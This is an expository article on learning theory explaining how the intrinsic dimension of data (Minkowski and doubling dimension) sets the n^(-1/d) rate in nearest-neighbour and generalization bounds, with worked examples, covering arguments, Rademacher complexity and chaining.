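# Intrinsic dimension of the data and the n^(-1/d) rate in generalization bounds

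## What do a learning rate and the intrinsic dimension of data mean?

In statistical learning theory, a learning rate describes how fast the error of a learned predictor falls as the number of training examples, n, grows. (It is unrelated to the learning rate of an optimizer, which is a step size.) Many learning rates follow a power law, in which the error falls roughly as n^(-α), where α is the learning-curve exponent. The intrinsic dimension of data, d, is the number of dimensions that the data occupy. It can be far smaller than the ambient dimension D, the number of coordinates in which the data are recorded. For example, a photograph with a million pixels is a point in a space with D = 1,000,000. But if a fixed camera photographs one object on a turntable under steady light, a single angle determines the whole picture, so the photographs trace out a closed curve and d = 1.

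If the error falls as n^(-α), halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as many examples, or four times as many when α = 1/2. If all we know about the target is that it varies smoothly, α is often close to 1/d, so the multiplier is about 2^d, which is 4 for d = 2, 1,024 for d = 10 and about a million for d = 20.

Dimension matters because a learner that knows only that nearby inputs have similar outputs needs training examples near every place where a new input might fall, and covering a space takes more points the more dimensions it has. In the standard example, given by Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) in *Mathematics of Data Science*, 100 evenly spaced points sample the unit interval at a spacing of 0.01, but the same spacing in a five-dimensional unit cube takes 10^10 points. A learning problem may therefore be feasible if the number of examples needed depends on d but not if it depends on D.

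### Training error, test error and excess risk

In supervised learning, an unknown probability distribution generates pairs of an input x and a label y. The learner receives n independent pairs and returns a predictor, a function that maps any input to a guess at its label. The learner tries to recover a target function, which in regression, where labels are numbers, is usually the average label at each input. A loss function scores each guess, for example by the squared difference between guess and label in regression, or by 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise in classification. The training error is the average loss over the n examples, and the test error is the expected loss on a new pair from the same distribution. The Bayes risk is the lowest possible test error, and it is above zero whenever the input does not fully determine the label.

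The generalization gap is the test error minus the training error. The excess risk is the test error minus the Bayes risk, which is the error of the best possible predictor.

The excess risk and the generalization gap can shrink at different rates. Suppose every label equals an unknown constant plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the learner predicts the average of its n labels. Under squared loss, its expected excess risk is exactly 1/n. Its training error is the sample variance of the labels, which fluctuates around 1 by about √(2/n). With 10,000 examples, the excess risk is about 0.0001 and the gap is typically about 0.014, over a hundred times larger. The fluctuation comes from the label noise and affects the best predictor's training error just as much, so it drops out when we compare the two predictors' test errors. The gap can also shrink faster than the excess risk. A learner that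 always predicts zero has a gap that shrinks like n^(-1/2), while its excess risk never shrinks.

A bound on the gap still implies a bound on the excess risk if it holds for every predictor in the class the learner chooses from. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the argument. Let G be the largest absolute gap over the class, and compare the learned predictor with any other member g.

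- The learned predictor's test error exceeds its training error by at most G.
- Its training error exceeds that of g by at most the optimization error, meaning whatever the training algorithm left on the table.
- The training error of g exceeds its test error by at most G.

Adding these up and choosing the best g shows that the excess risk is at most the approximation error (how far the best member of the class falls short of the Bayes risk) plus 2G plus the optimization error. This bound can be loose, since G shrinks no faster than n^(-1/2) in the example of the unknown constant. Jiao and colleagues therefore present a second decomposition, which keeps a negative excess-risk term inside the statistical part and allows faster rates under suitable conditions on variance and complexity.

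The exponent also depends on whether the error is squared. If the mean squared error falls as n^(-2α), the typical size of an error falls as n^(-α), so the exponents two papers report may differ by a factor of two for this reason alone.

### Smooth functions and counting balls

The usual way to make "varies smoothly" precise is the Lipschitz condition. A function f is Lipschitz with constant L if |f(x) − f(x′)| is at most L times the distance between x and x′, for every pair of inputs. If the temperature along a road changes by at most 2 degrees per kilometre, then L = 2, and a thermometer reading determines the temperature 500 metres away to within one degree. The square root is not Lipschitz on the interval from 0 to 1 for any L, because its slope grows without limit near zero. The condition requires only a distance between inputs, so it also applies to data without coordinates, such as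 strings of text under edit distance (the minimum number of single-character changes that turn one string into another). *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer, 2018) was motivated partly by this case.

A ball of radius ε around a point consists of everything within distance ε of it. The covering number N(ε) of a set is the smallest number of such balls needed to cover it. The packing number is the largest number of points in the set with every two at least ε apart. For a segment of length 1 and ε = 0.1, the covering number is 5, since each ball covers a length of at most 0.2, and the packing number is 11, with points at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.

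Covering and packing numbers bound each other at comparable scales. Suppose we place points from the set one at a time, each at least ε from all the earlier ones, until no more fit. Every other point of the set then lies within ε of a placed point, so the balls of radius ε around the placed points cover the set, and N(ε) is at most the packing number. Conversely, two points more than 2ε apart cannot lie in the same ball of radius ε, so N(ε) is at least the number of points in any subset with that spacing.

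For a cube of side 1 in D dimensions, it is easiest to measure distance by the largest difference in any single coordinate, because balls of radius ε are then small cubes of side 2ε. When ε = 0.05, the small cubes have side 0.1, and 10^D of them fill the large cube. That is 1,000 when D = 3 and ten billion when D = 10. In general, the count is about (1/(2ε))^D. Round balls change the constant in front of ε^(-D) but not the exponent, because their volume also scales as ε^D.

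A curve of length 10 inside the same cube can be cut into 100 pieces of length 0.1. Every point of a piece lies within 0.05 of the piece's midpoint, because the straight-line distance between two points never exceeds the distance along the curve. So 100 balls of radius 0.05 cover the curve. For a curve of length ℓ and balls of radius ε, the count is about ℓ/(2ε), whatever the cube's dimension D. Halving ε doubles the count for the curve but multiplies the count for the cube by 2^D.

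### Minkowski dimension

The Minkowski dimension, also called the box-counting dimension, is the exponent d when the count N(ε) grows like ε^(-d) as ε shrinks. Formally, it is the limit of log N(ε) / log(1/ε) as ε goes to 0. The curve has dimension 1 and the cube has dimension D, but the dimension need not be a whole number. The Cantor set is what remains of a segment of length 1 after removing its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. After k rounds there are 2^k pieces of length 3^(-k), so the Cantor set has dimension log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. Hamm and Steinwart (2021), in *Adaptive Learning Rates for Support Vector Machines*, give the Lorenz attractor as an example closer to real data. It is the set on which the states of a simple model of atmospheric convection settle, and its estimated dimension is about 1.98. They argue that meteorological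 datasets may plausibly have a similar fractal structure.

In their learning theory, Hamm and Steinwart assume that N(ε) ≤ C·ε^(-d) for every ε between 0 and 1, where N(ε) is the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the support of the input distribution, roughly the region where inputs can occur. The constant C matters as well as d. Curves of length 10 and 10,000 both have dimension 1, but at fine scales the longer one takes a thousand times as many balls to cover. A curve that winds tightly enough can look like a solid block at every scale coarser than the spacing between its folds.

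### Doubling dimension and the packing lemma

Minkowski dimension describes a whole set in the limit of very small balls, while doubling dimension describes the worst case over all locations and scales. If λ is the smallest number such that any ball in the space can be covered by λ balls of half its radius, the doubling dimension is log₂ λ. On a line, a ball is a segment, and two segments of half its length cover it, so the doubling dimension is 1. In the plane, covering a disc takes seven discs of half its radius, one in the middle and six around it, so the doubling dimension is log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

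The Minkowski dimension and the doubling dimension of the same set can be very different. A set of 1,024 points, each at distance 1 from every other, has Minkowski dimension 0 because no cover ever needs more than 1,024 balls. But a ball of radius 1 around any point contains all the points, while a ball of radius 1/2 contains only its own centre. Covering the larger ball therefore takes 1,024 of the smaller ones, so λ = 1,024 and the doubling dimension is 10.

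Doubling dimension is useful because one can apply the halving step again and again. Start with a space of finite diameter, the largest distance between any two of its points. One ball with that radius covers everything; λ balls of half the radius do too, then λ² balls of a quarter of the radius, and so on. Continuing until the radius drops to ε or below gives the covering bound that Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer (2015), in *Adaptive Metric Dimensionality Reduction*, use:

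N(ε) ≤ (2·diameter/ε)^(doubling dimension)

The factor 2 comes from rounding the number of halvings up to a whole number. The Minkowski dimension of a bounded set therefore never exceeds its doubling dimension, as Hamm and Steinwart also show.

The packing lemma gives the same bound for separated points. If every two points of a finite set are at least ε apart, the set has at most (2·diameter/ε)^(doubling dimension) members. To prove this, we can cover the set by repeated halving until each piece is too small to hold two points that are ε apart. Each piece then holds at most one point, so there are no more points than pieces. The factor of 2 comes from a variant of the definition that halves the diameters of sets. Halving the radii of balls, as above, gives a factor of 4 instead. *How to Complete a Doubling Metric* (2007) notes that the various definitions in use agree up to a constant factor,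 so the choice makes little difference. With diameter 1 and ε = 0.1, the lemma allows at most 8,000 points if the doubling dimension is 3 and about 10^13 if it is 10.

The doubling dimension of d-dimensional Euclidean space is within a constant factor of d, but exceeds d when d ≥ 2. A half-radius ball has 2^(-d) of the volume of the full ball, so a cover needs at least 2^d of them, and strictly more for d ≥ 2 because the smaller balls cannot cover the full ball without overlapping. For an upper bound, suppose we choose as many points as possible in a ball of radius r with every two more than r/2 apart. Balls of radius r/2 around these points cover the original ball, since otherwise we could add another point. Balls of radius r/4 around the same points do not overlap and all fit inside a ball of radius 5r/4, so there are at most 5^d points. Taking base-2 logarithms, the doubling dimension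 lies between d and about 2.32d.

This matters when the dimension appears in an exponent. If a theorem bounds the error by n^(-1/(doubling dimension)) for data spread over a disc, halving the bound takes 7 times as much data, compared with 4 times for d = 2. For d = 10, the multiplier could be anywhere from 1,024 to nearly ten million. A rate in terms of doubling dimension can therefore be correct but pessimistic, so Hamm and Steinwart prefer Minkowski dimension, which matches the familiar value on familiar sets. Doubling dimension has the advantage of generality, since it is defined for any space with a distance, including strings under edit distance.

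### Doubling measures and manifolds

Neither dimension takes account of how often data fall in each part of the space, but a doubling measure does. It is a probability distribution in which halving the radius of a ball around any point of the space divides the ball's probability by at most a fixed factor C, so log₂ C acts as a dimension. For the uniform distribution on a segment, C = 2, which gives dimension 1. In *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, Kpotufe (2011) builds further examples from near-uniform distributions on flat d-dimensional pieces of a larger space.

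The constant can also be large for reasons that have little to do with geometry. Suppose 99.9% of the probability is spread uniformly over one short segment and 0.1% over another segment far away. A ball centered on a point of the rare segment and just wide enough to contain all of the common one has probability 1. A ball with half that radius has probability 0.001, so C is at least 1,000 and the dimension is about 10, even though the data lie on two line segments. To avoid this, Kpotufe defines the dimension locally, using only balls up to a certain radius around the point where one wants a prediction. In this example, the local dimension is 1 near any point of either segment.

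The most familiar model of low-dimensional data is the manifold, a smooth curved set that looks like ordinary d-dimensional space close up. The surface of the Earth is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space, since two numbers, latitude and longitude, locate any point. The photographs from the turntable lie on a one-dimensional manifold if they change smoothly with the angle. Two crossing line segments do not form a manifold, because no neighbourhood of the crossing looks like a piece of a line, but they have Minkowski dimension 1.

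A bounded d-dimensional manifold has Minkowski dimension d. According to *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko et al., 2025), several other standard notions of dimension, including Hausdorff and topological dimension, also equal d for smooth manifolds. Doubling dimension can differ from d, but it is at most a multiple of d that depends on how sharply the manifold curves.

A common way to control that curving is through the reach, the distance one can go from the manifold before the nearest point on it stops being unique. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because all its points are equally near the centre. A curve that bends sharply or passes close to itself has a small reach.

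Binnie and colleagues stress that a dataset has no intrinsic dimension. Some curve passes through any finite set of points, so any dataset could be called one-dimensional, though the curve would be very contorted and have a tiny reach. Only the support of the distribution behind the data has a dimension, and estimates of it from a sample are subject to statistical error.

### The curse of dimensionality, and two other kinds of dimension

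The phrase "curse of dimensionality" comes from Richard Bellman, the founder of dynamic programming, a method that solves a problem of many successive decisions by tabulating the value of every possible state. Ellis (2024), in *The Curse of Dimensionality*, quotes it from the preface to a 1956 technical report, where Bellman uses it to describe the difficulties caused by a large number of variables. The original concern was computer memory. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, observed that a table with 100 values for each of three variables has a million entries, more than the computers of the time could handle. They instead approximated the function by polynomials, which for five variables replaced 10^10 table entries with 3,003 coefficients. So the number of values needed grows exponentially with the number of variables when we assume very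 little about the function, and a stronger assumption can remove this growth.

In learning, the curse of dimensionality concerns the number of examples needed rather than memory. Kpotufe states that for any regression method that does not fix the form of the target in advance, there is a distribution on D-dimensional space for which the error falls no faster than n^(-1/O(D)), where O(D) is a quantity at most proportional to D. Work on intrinsic dimension aims to replace D in this rate with the intrinsic dimension d.

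The dimension of the data is also distinct from the number of parameters in a model. A linear predictor on the megapixel photographs from the turntable has 1,000,001 parameters, and a large neural network might have a billion, but the photographs lie on the same curve whichever model we train. Parameter count is also only one way to measure a model's complexity. Jiao and colleagues review bounds for networks whose weights are limited in size, and these bounds remain meaningful when parameters outnumber examples.

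Some other generalization bounds use a fractal dimension of the training trajectory. A network's weights are a point in a space with one coordinate per parameter. Training moves this point, and the positions it visits can form a set of non-integer dimension. These bounds measure the complexity of a set of weights, whereas bounds in d measure the complexity of a set of inputs. Changing the optimizer's step size can change the dimension of the trajectory, but not d.

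## Why does the distance to the nearest training example set the rate?

Suppose the labels contain no noise, so each training label equals the value of the target function F at its input, and suppose a learned function f matches every training label. Let x be a new input and x̂ the training input nearest to it. If f is Lipschitz with constant K_f and F is Lipschitz with constant K_F, then between x̂ and x the value of f changes by at most K_f·|x − x̂| and the value of F by at most K_F·|x − x̂|. The two functions agree at x̂, so

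|f(x) − F(x)| ≤ (K_f + K_F)·|x − x̂|

On the road where the temperature changes by at most 2 degrees per kilometre, a curve that passes through the thermometer readings and changes no faster is off by at most 0.4 degrees at a point 100 metres from the nearest thermometer. The nearest-neighbour rule does slightly better. At x it predicts F(x̂), the label of the nearest example x̂, so its error is at most K_F·|x − x̂|.

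If the two constants stay fixed as n grows, the error bound shrinks at the same rate as the distance to the nearest training example. Finding that rate takes geometry and a little probability.

### Cells of one size

If N(ε) balls of radius ε cover the space, we can assign each point to the first ball that contains it. This divides the space into N(ε) cells, and any two points in the same cell are at most 2ε apart. If a new input falls in a cell that contains a training example, its nearest training example is therefore at most 2ε away.

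The difficulty is cells without examples. Consider a cell with probability p. A new input lands in it with probability p, and n independent examples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). The chance of both is at most p·e^(−pn). This is small for a rare cell, because the new input seldom lands there, and small for a common cell, because some example almost certainly does. The worst case is p = 1/n, where the value is 1/(e·n). Adding up the cells gives

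probability of landing in an empty cell ≤ N(ε)/(e·n)

for any distribution of the inputs. With a million examples and a unit square cut into 10,000 cells of side 0.01, the probability is below 0.4%. In a ten-dimensional cube, even cells of side 0.1 number ten billion, and the bound is far above 1, so it tells us nothing.

If an input lands in an empty cell, a crude upper bound on the distance to its nearest example is the diameter of the whole space. The expected distance over all inputs is then at most 2ε + diameter·N(ε)/(e·n). Smaller cells reduce the first term and increase the second. If N(ε) grows like ε^(-d), the two terms balance when ε^(d+1) is about 1/n, so the expected distance falls at least as fast as n^(-1/(d+1)). Cesa-Bianchi (2024) does this calculation for a cube of side 2 in *Risk Analysis for Nearest-Neighbor* and gets an upper bound of 4√d·n^(-1/(d+1)).

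### Cells of every size

The extra 1 in the exponent comes from that crude estimate. An input in an empty cell usually has an example in a nearby cell, not on the far side of the space. We can use this by applying the same estimate at every scale.

Let T be the distance from the new input to its nearest example. If T is larger than t, then a cell of radius t/2 around the new input must be empty, so the probability that T exceeds t is at most N(t/2)/(e·n). Now suppose N(ε) ≤ C·ε^(-d) at every scale up to the diameter. The probability is then at most (t₀/t)^d, where t₀ = 2·(C/(e·n))^(1/d). The expected value of T is the integral of this probability over all t. Below t₀ we use the trivial bound of 1, which contributes t₀. Above t₀, the integral of (t₀/t)^d is t₀/(d − 1). So for d > 1,

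expected distance ≤ (d/(d − 1))·2·(C/(e·n))^(1/d)

which is n^(-1/d) times a constant. The saving is real: the first argument needs about ε^(-(d+1)) examples to bring the distance down to ε, and the second needs about ε^(-d), fewer by a factor of 1/ε. A similar loss appears in *k*-nearest-neighbour regression, which averages the labels of the k nearest examples. There, according to *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025), a covering argument asks for more data than a sharper analysis by a factor of (1/ε)·log(1/ε), where ε is the target error.

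Kulkarni and Posner (1995), in *Rates of convergence of nearest neighbor estimation under arbitrary sampling*, first derived nearest-neighbour rates from covering numbers in this generality. Biau, Cérou and Guyader (2010), in *On the Rate of Convergence of the Bagged Nearest Neighbor Estimate*, extended the result from the nearest example to the i-th nearest. They integrate the squared distance, which falls as n^(-2/d) for d ≥ 3 but has an extra factor of log n at d = 2.

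That logarithm is also an artefact. *Lectures on the Nearest Neighbor Method* (Biau and Devroye, 2015) removes it with a volume argument. The n examples and the new input are n + 1 points in a unit cube. If we draw a ball around each point with radius half the distance to its nearest neighbour, the balls do not overlap, and all fit inside a slightly larger cube. Their total volume therefore has a fixed limit, so the average of (distance)^d over the points is at most a constant divided by n + 1. The new input is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 points, so the same bound holds for its expected (distance)^d.

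When new inputs fall uniformly over a cube, rearranging the examples can't shorten the typical distance to the nearest one by much. In ten dimensions, a ball of radius 0.2 has a volume of about 2.6 × 10^(-7), so balls of that radius around a million examples fill at most 26% of the unit cube. At least 74% of new inputs therefore lie more than 0.2 from every example.

The d in the first argument's rate is the intrinsic dimension, not the ambient dimension D, because only cells that cover the support of the distribution enter the count. For the turntable photographs, N(ε) grows like 1/ε even with a million pixels per photograph. Biau and Devroye's volume argument would give n^(-1/D), but they prove separately that the distance shrinks faster than this for any distribution that puts all its probability on a set of zero volume, such as a curve inside a cube. We can use the covering number to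 find how much faster.

Both arguments need a bounded space. Biau and Devroye point out that on the real line, a distribution with long enough tails has an infinite expected squared distance to the nearest training example, because the largest observation can lie very far from the second largest. The proof in *Stability Bounds for Smooth Optimal Transport Maps and their Statistical Implications* (2025) replaces boundedness with a moment condition, which limits how much probability can lie in the tails.

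The covering argument also needs the triangle inequality, since otherwise two points in one small ball could be far apart. Some distances used in practice violate it. Gottlieb and Kontorovich (2018), in *Nearly optimal classification for semimetrics*, construct an extreme case. They place m points one unit apart on a line and give each a twin very close to it, but set the distance between any two twins to m − 1. A ball of radius 2 around a point on the line then contains several twins that are m − 1 apart. The doubling dimension of this space stays bounded as m grows, even though half its points are m − 1 apart from one another.

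### The rate in numbers

The table gives n^(-1/d) for three sample sizes, and the factor by which n must grow to halve it.

| d | n = 10^4 | n = 10^6 | n = 10^9 | Growth in n that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00003 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.063 | 0.016 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.35 | about a million |
| 40 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.60 | about a trillion |

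At d = 40, going from ten thousand examples to a billion cuts the error bound by only a quarter. These figures leave out the constants. If the outputs range from 0 to 1 and K_f + K_F = 2, the 0.71 becomes a bound of 1.4, which is larger than any possible error.

Nearest-neighbour distances can be measured directly, without estimating d first. The fraction of examples whose nearest other example lies within r estimates the probability that a new input lies within r of the sample. According to a theorem in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025), the mean squared error of this estimate is at most 7/n for any distribution on any metric space, so the typical error for 10,000 examples is below 0.03. Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2020), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, define the effective dimension of a dataset as the d for which the measured nearest-neighbour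 distance falls as n^(-1/d).

### The same argument for an interpolating network

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, apply this argument to neural networks. In their Theorem 1, the training and test inputs come independently and uniformly from a compact d-dimensional manifold, and the network interpolates, meaning that it matches the target on every training example. The loss is zero when the prediction is correct and is Lipschitz in the prediction, with constant K_L. Then the expected test loss is at most a constant times

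K_L·max(K_f, K_F)·n^(-1/d)

The proof multiplies the inequality at the start of this section by K_L, averages over test inputs and training sets, and substitutes the n^(-1/d) rate for the nearest-neighbour distance. (Replacing the sum of the two constants by the larger one changes the bound by at most a factor of two.) The proof does not depend on the architecture. The network has far more parameters than training examples in this setting, but the proof uses only the fact that it fits the data. The manifold matters only through the nearest-neighbour distance, so a covering condition would work equally well.

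For squared error, squaring the inequality before averaging gives n^(-2/d) for d ≥ 2. Bahri and colleagues argue that the true loss often follows a power law n^(-c/d) with c at least 2. The loss is at its minimum of zero at the nearest training example, so it grows at least quadratically with distance if the target, the network and the loss are all smooth enough to expand in a power series around that example.

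### Does the model have to match the labels exactly?

If f fits the training labels to within δ, the same derivation bounds the error by (K_f + K_F)·|x − x̂| + δ, so the rate still holds as long as δ shrinks at least as fast as n^(-1/d).

Noise is a bigger problem, because a model that matches noisy labels does not match the target. *On k-nearest-neighbor regression in metric spaces* (Györfi, Pestov and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which a fair coin flip decides whether each label is +1 or −1, so the target is zero everywhere. A prediction that averages k neighbours has a mean squared error of exactly 1/k, so the error of the single nearest neighbour is 1 for every n. Averaging over more neighbours as n grows removes the noise, but it also changes the exponent in the rate.

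For classification, Cesa-Bianchi assumes two classes and a probability of the second class that is Lipschitz in x with constant c. The expected error rate of the nearest-neighbour rule is then at most 4c√d·n^(-1/(d+1)) plus twice the Bayes risk, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier. The first term comes from the distance to the nearest training example and shrinks to zero as n grows. If the best possible classifier makes 5% mistakes, the bound therefore approaches 10%.

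Without noise, the mean squared error of one-nearest-neighbour prediction goes to zero as the sample grows, even for targets with jumps. Györfi and colleagues prove this under mild conditions that hold in Euclidean space, without assuming that the target is smooth, but they give no rate for that case. The exponent 1/d comes from the Lipschitz condition.

### Does the Lipschitz constant stay fixed?

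A function can match every training example and still take any value between them. Suppose the examples sit at 0, 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1, and the learned function is f(x) = F(x) + sin(πnx), where F is the true function. The sine is zero at every example, so f fits the data perfectly, but halfway between two neighboring examples it is off by 1 for every n. The error doesn't shrink as the examples get closer together because the slope of f grows to about πn.

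Even if K_f grows only as n^(1/d), the bound does not improve as n increases. For d = 10, this means K_f rises only fourfold while n rises a millionfold. Noisy labels force this growth in any interpolating function, because two examples about n^(-1/d) apart with labels +1 and −1 require a slope of about 2·n^(1/d) between them.

With noiseless labels, a function can interpolate the training examples with a Lipschitz constant no larger than the target's, K_F. At each x, one such function takes the smallest value of yᵢ + K_F·|x − xᵢ| over all examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). It matches every label because, at each training point, the target's Lipschitz condition prevents any other example from giving a value below that point's label.

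There is only partial evidence that training finds a function with such a small K_f. *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks* (2026) cites research in which gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, favours solutions with small norm, among other properties. Small weights limit K_f because the product of the layers' norms bounds the Lipschitz constant of a network with the usual activation functions. But this helps with the rate only if the norms stay bounded as n increases.

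*On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) connects K_f to the optimizer more directly. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on small random batches, tends to leave solutions where small disturbances of the weights grow from step to step, so it settles where the output is not too sensitive to the weights. Because the first layer multiplies the input by weights, low sensitivity to those weights implies low sensitivity to the input, provided the inputs are not too small and the first-layer weights not too large. This bounds the slope at each training example and in a neighbourhood around it. Theorem 1 needs a bound that holds farther out, because when d is large a new input can lie far outside the neighbourhood of even its nearest training example.

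### Do the test data come from the same distribution?

The cell argument uses the same probability p for the new input and for the examples, and its conclusion can fail completely if the two probabilities differ. For a fixed point x outside the support of the training distribution, Biau and Devroye prove that the distance to the nearest example converges to the distance between x and the support. If someone dims the lamp above the turntable after the training photographs are taken, the new photographs lie off the old curve. However many more pictures are taken under the old lamp, the nearest one will be no closer than the curve.

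A shift within the support of the training distribution does much less harm than a shift outside it. Suppose all test inputs fall in a region that holds 1% of the training distribution, and are distributed within it as the training data are. About n/100 examples lie in the region, so the bound on the distance rises by a factor of 100^(1/d), which is 10 for d = 2 but only about 1.6 for d = 10. The factor is smaller in high dimension because the bound changes slowly with n, whether examples are added or removed.

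Distances to the nearest example can be bounded without assuming independent inputs, if each new input joins the examples after the learner has predicted its label. *Online Consistency of the Nearest Neighbor Rule* (2024) shows that in any sequence of inputs, even one chosen by an adversary, the number of inputs farther than r from all earlier ones is at most the packing number at r, because all such inputs are more than r apart from one another. For diameter 1, doubling dimension 3 and r = 0.1, the packing lemma therefore limits the number of such inputs to 8,000, however long the sequence runs. Kulkarni and Posner obtain the same n^(-2/d) rate for bounded sets in d dimensions under arbitrary sampling as under independent sampling, but for the average risk over the whole sequence, so the error on any particular input, including the next one, can still be large.

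## How does the same exponent bound the gap between training and test error?

The nearest-example argument covers only models that fit their training labels, and it fails when those labels are noisy. Another argument, which needs neither an exact fit nor clean labels, bounds the generalization gap of every Lipschitz function at once. It therefore applies to whichever one training returns, and in three or more dimensions it also gives the n^(-1/d) rate.

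With noiseless labels, the loss of a predictor is a function h of the input, and h is Lipschitz if the predictor, the target and the loss function are. The gap between training and test error is the difference between the average of h over the n training examples and its average over the whole distribution. After dividing h by its Lipschitz constant, we need to know how far apart these two averages can be for a 1-Lipschitz function.

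For a function chosen before seeing the data, the training and test averages differ by about 1/√n in any dimension, because the training average is a mean of n independent numbers. But training chooses the function using the data, and may choose one for which the sample is unrepresentative. A safe bound must therefore cover the largest gap over the whole class. Below, we assume the data space has diameter 1. Adding a constant to h shifts both averages equally, so we can also assume that h takes values between −1 and 1.

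### From a cover of the data to a cover of the functions

There are infinitely many 1-Lipschitz functions, but finitely many are enough if we ignore differences of up to ε. We cover the data space with balls of radius ε/4 and, for each function, list its values at the centres, rounded to the nearest multiple of ε/2. Two functions with the same list differ by at most ε everywhere, because moving from a point to a nearby centre changes each function by at most ε/4, and rounding changes it by at most another ε/4. If we keep one function for each list that occurs, every 1-Lipschitz function is within ε of one we kept.

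How many lists can occur? If the space is connected, we can visit the balls in an order where each overlaps an earlier one. The two centres are then at most ε/2 apart, so the rounded value moves by at most two steps of the grid, which leaves five choices. The number of lists is therefore at most (4/ε + 1)·5^(N(ε/4) − 1), and its logarithm grows like the covering number of the data space. Writing M(ε) for the number of functions we need,

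log M(ε) ≤ C·ε^(-d)

In the unit square, with distance measured by the largest coordinate difference, ε = 0.2 requires 100 balls and gives about 10^70 lists. Halving ε to 0.1 increases the number of balls to 400 and the number of lists to about 10^280.

A class this rich does need that many functions. Suppose we choose points at least 2ε apart and put a tent of height ε and slope 1 on each, pointing up or down. Every pattern of ups and downs gives a 1-Lipschitz function, and any two patterns differ by 2ε at some point. K points give 2^K such functions, and the largest possible K also grows like ε^(-d).

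*Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions* (von Luxburg and Bousquet, 2004) brought these estimates, which go back to Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov, into the study of classifiers on general metric spaces. Under a further condition on the space, the paper replaces the 5 with a 2. If the space consists of separate pieces, the value at one centre may not restrict the value at the next, and the bound on log M(ε) gains an extra factor of log(1/ε).

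### Fitting coin flips

The Rademacher complexity of a class measures how well its functions can fit random noise. Each of the n inputs gets an independent random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability. A function's score is the average over the inputs of its value times the sign, and the Rademacher complexity is the expected value of the highest score in the class. It is 0 for a class with a single function, because that function's score averages to 0 over the random signs, and 1 for a class of ±1-valued functions that can match every pattern of signs.

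The expected largest gap between the sample average and the true average is at most twice the Rademacher complexity. To prove this, suppose we draw a second sample of n examples. The expected largest gap is at most the expected largest difference between the two samples' averages. Swapping the i-th example of one sample with the i-th of the other doesn't change their joint distribution, so we can decide each swap by a coin flip. The difference then splits into two terms, one for each sample, that measure how well a function's values match the coin flips. The expected largest value of each term is the Rademacher complexity, which gives the factor of two.

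The argument survives noisy labels. For labels of ±1 and a loss that falls linearly from 1 to 0 as label times prediction rises from 0 to 1, von Luxburg and Bousquet show that with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has

test error ≤ training error + 2·(Rademacher complexity) + √(8·log(2/δ)/n)

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.054. It does not depend on the dimension, which affects the bound only through the complexity.

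If the inputs are all at least s apart, the Rademacher complexity of the 1-Lipschitz functions is at least s/2. For any choice of random signs, some 1-Lipschitz function equals +s/2 at every input with a positive sign and −s/2 at every other, so its average product with the signs is s/2. On an evenly spaced grid, s is about n^(-1/d).

### Chaining

For a matching upper bound, we can start with a finite class. If M functions each have typical size r on the sample, their Rademacher complexity is at most r·√(2·log M/n). (Rebeschini's *Covering Numbers Bounds for Rademacher Complexity. Chaining* uses the case r = 1.) This is because each function's score is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation r/√n, and the largest of M such scores grows only as √(2·log M).

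Replacing every Lipschitz function by the nearest of the M(ε) representatives adds an error of ε, and the bound for the finite class adds about √(ε^(-d)/n). The two terms balance at ε = n^(-1/(d+2)), which is slower than the n^(-1/d) rate. As with cells of one size in the nearest-neighbour argument, the rate is slower because the argument uses a single scale.

Chaining uses all scales. For each function f, let f₁ be a representative within 1/2 of it, f₂ one within 1/4, and so on down to f_J, within 2^(-J). Then

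f = f₁ + (f₂ − f₁) + … + (f_J − f_(J−1)) + (f − f_J)

The j-th link, f_j − f_(j−1), is never larger than 2^(-j) + 2^(-(j−1)) = 3·2^(-j), because both functions are close to f. (For j = 1 we take f₀ = 0, which is within 1 of everything.) There are at most M(2^(-j))² possible links, so the finite-class bound limits their complexity to

3·2^(-j)·√(4·log M(2^(-j))/n) ≤ 6√C·2^(j(d/2 − 1))/√n

The fine links here are numerous but small, whereas the single-scale argument treated each of its many fine representatives as if it had size 1.

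From one link to the next, the contribution changes by a factor of 2^(d/2 − 1), which is 0.71 for d = 1, exactly 1 for d = 2, 1.41 for d = 3 and 16 for d = 10. The remainder f − f_J adds at most 2^(-J), and we stop the chain where going further no longer pays. Replacing the sum by an integral gives the usual form of the bound, named after Richard Dudley:

Rademacher complexity ≤ 4α + (12/√n)·∫ √(log M(t)) dt

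The integral runs from α to 1, where we can choose the cut-off α. Since √(log M(t)) is at most √C·t^(-d/2), we can bound the integral by integrating a power of t.

| d | Integral of t^(-d/2) from α to 1 | Cut-off α | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 2, even for α = 0 | 0 | n^(-1/2) |
| 2 | log(1/α) | n^(-1/2) | n^(-1/2)·log n |
| 3 or more | at most (2/(d − 2))·α^(1 − d/2) | n^(-1/d) | n^(-1/d) |

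When d < 2, the coarse links contribute most, so the worst functions are broad trends, such as f(x) = x on a segment, and the gap is ordinary sampling error. When d > 2, the finest links contribute most, and the worst functions wiggle at the spacing of the examples. When d = 2, every scale contributes equally, and the logarithm comes from the number of scales. In high dimension the chain is very short. For a million examples and d = 10, the cut-off is 0.25, which the chain reaches after two halvings.

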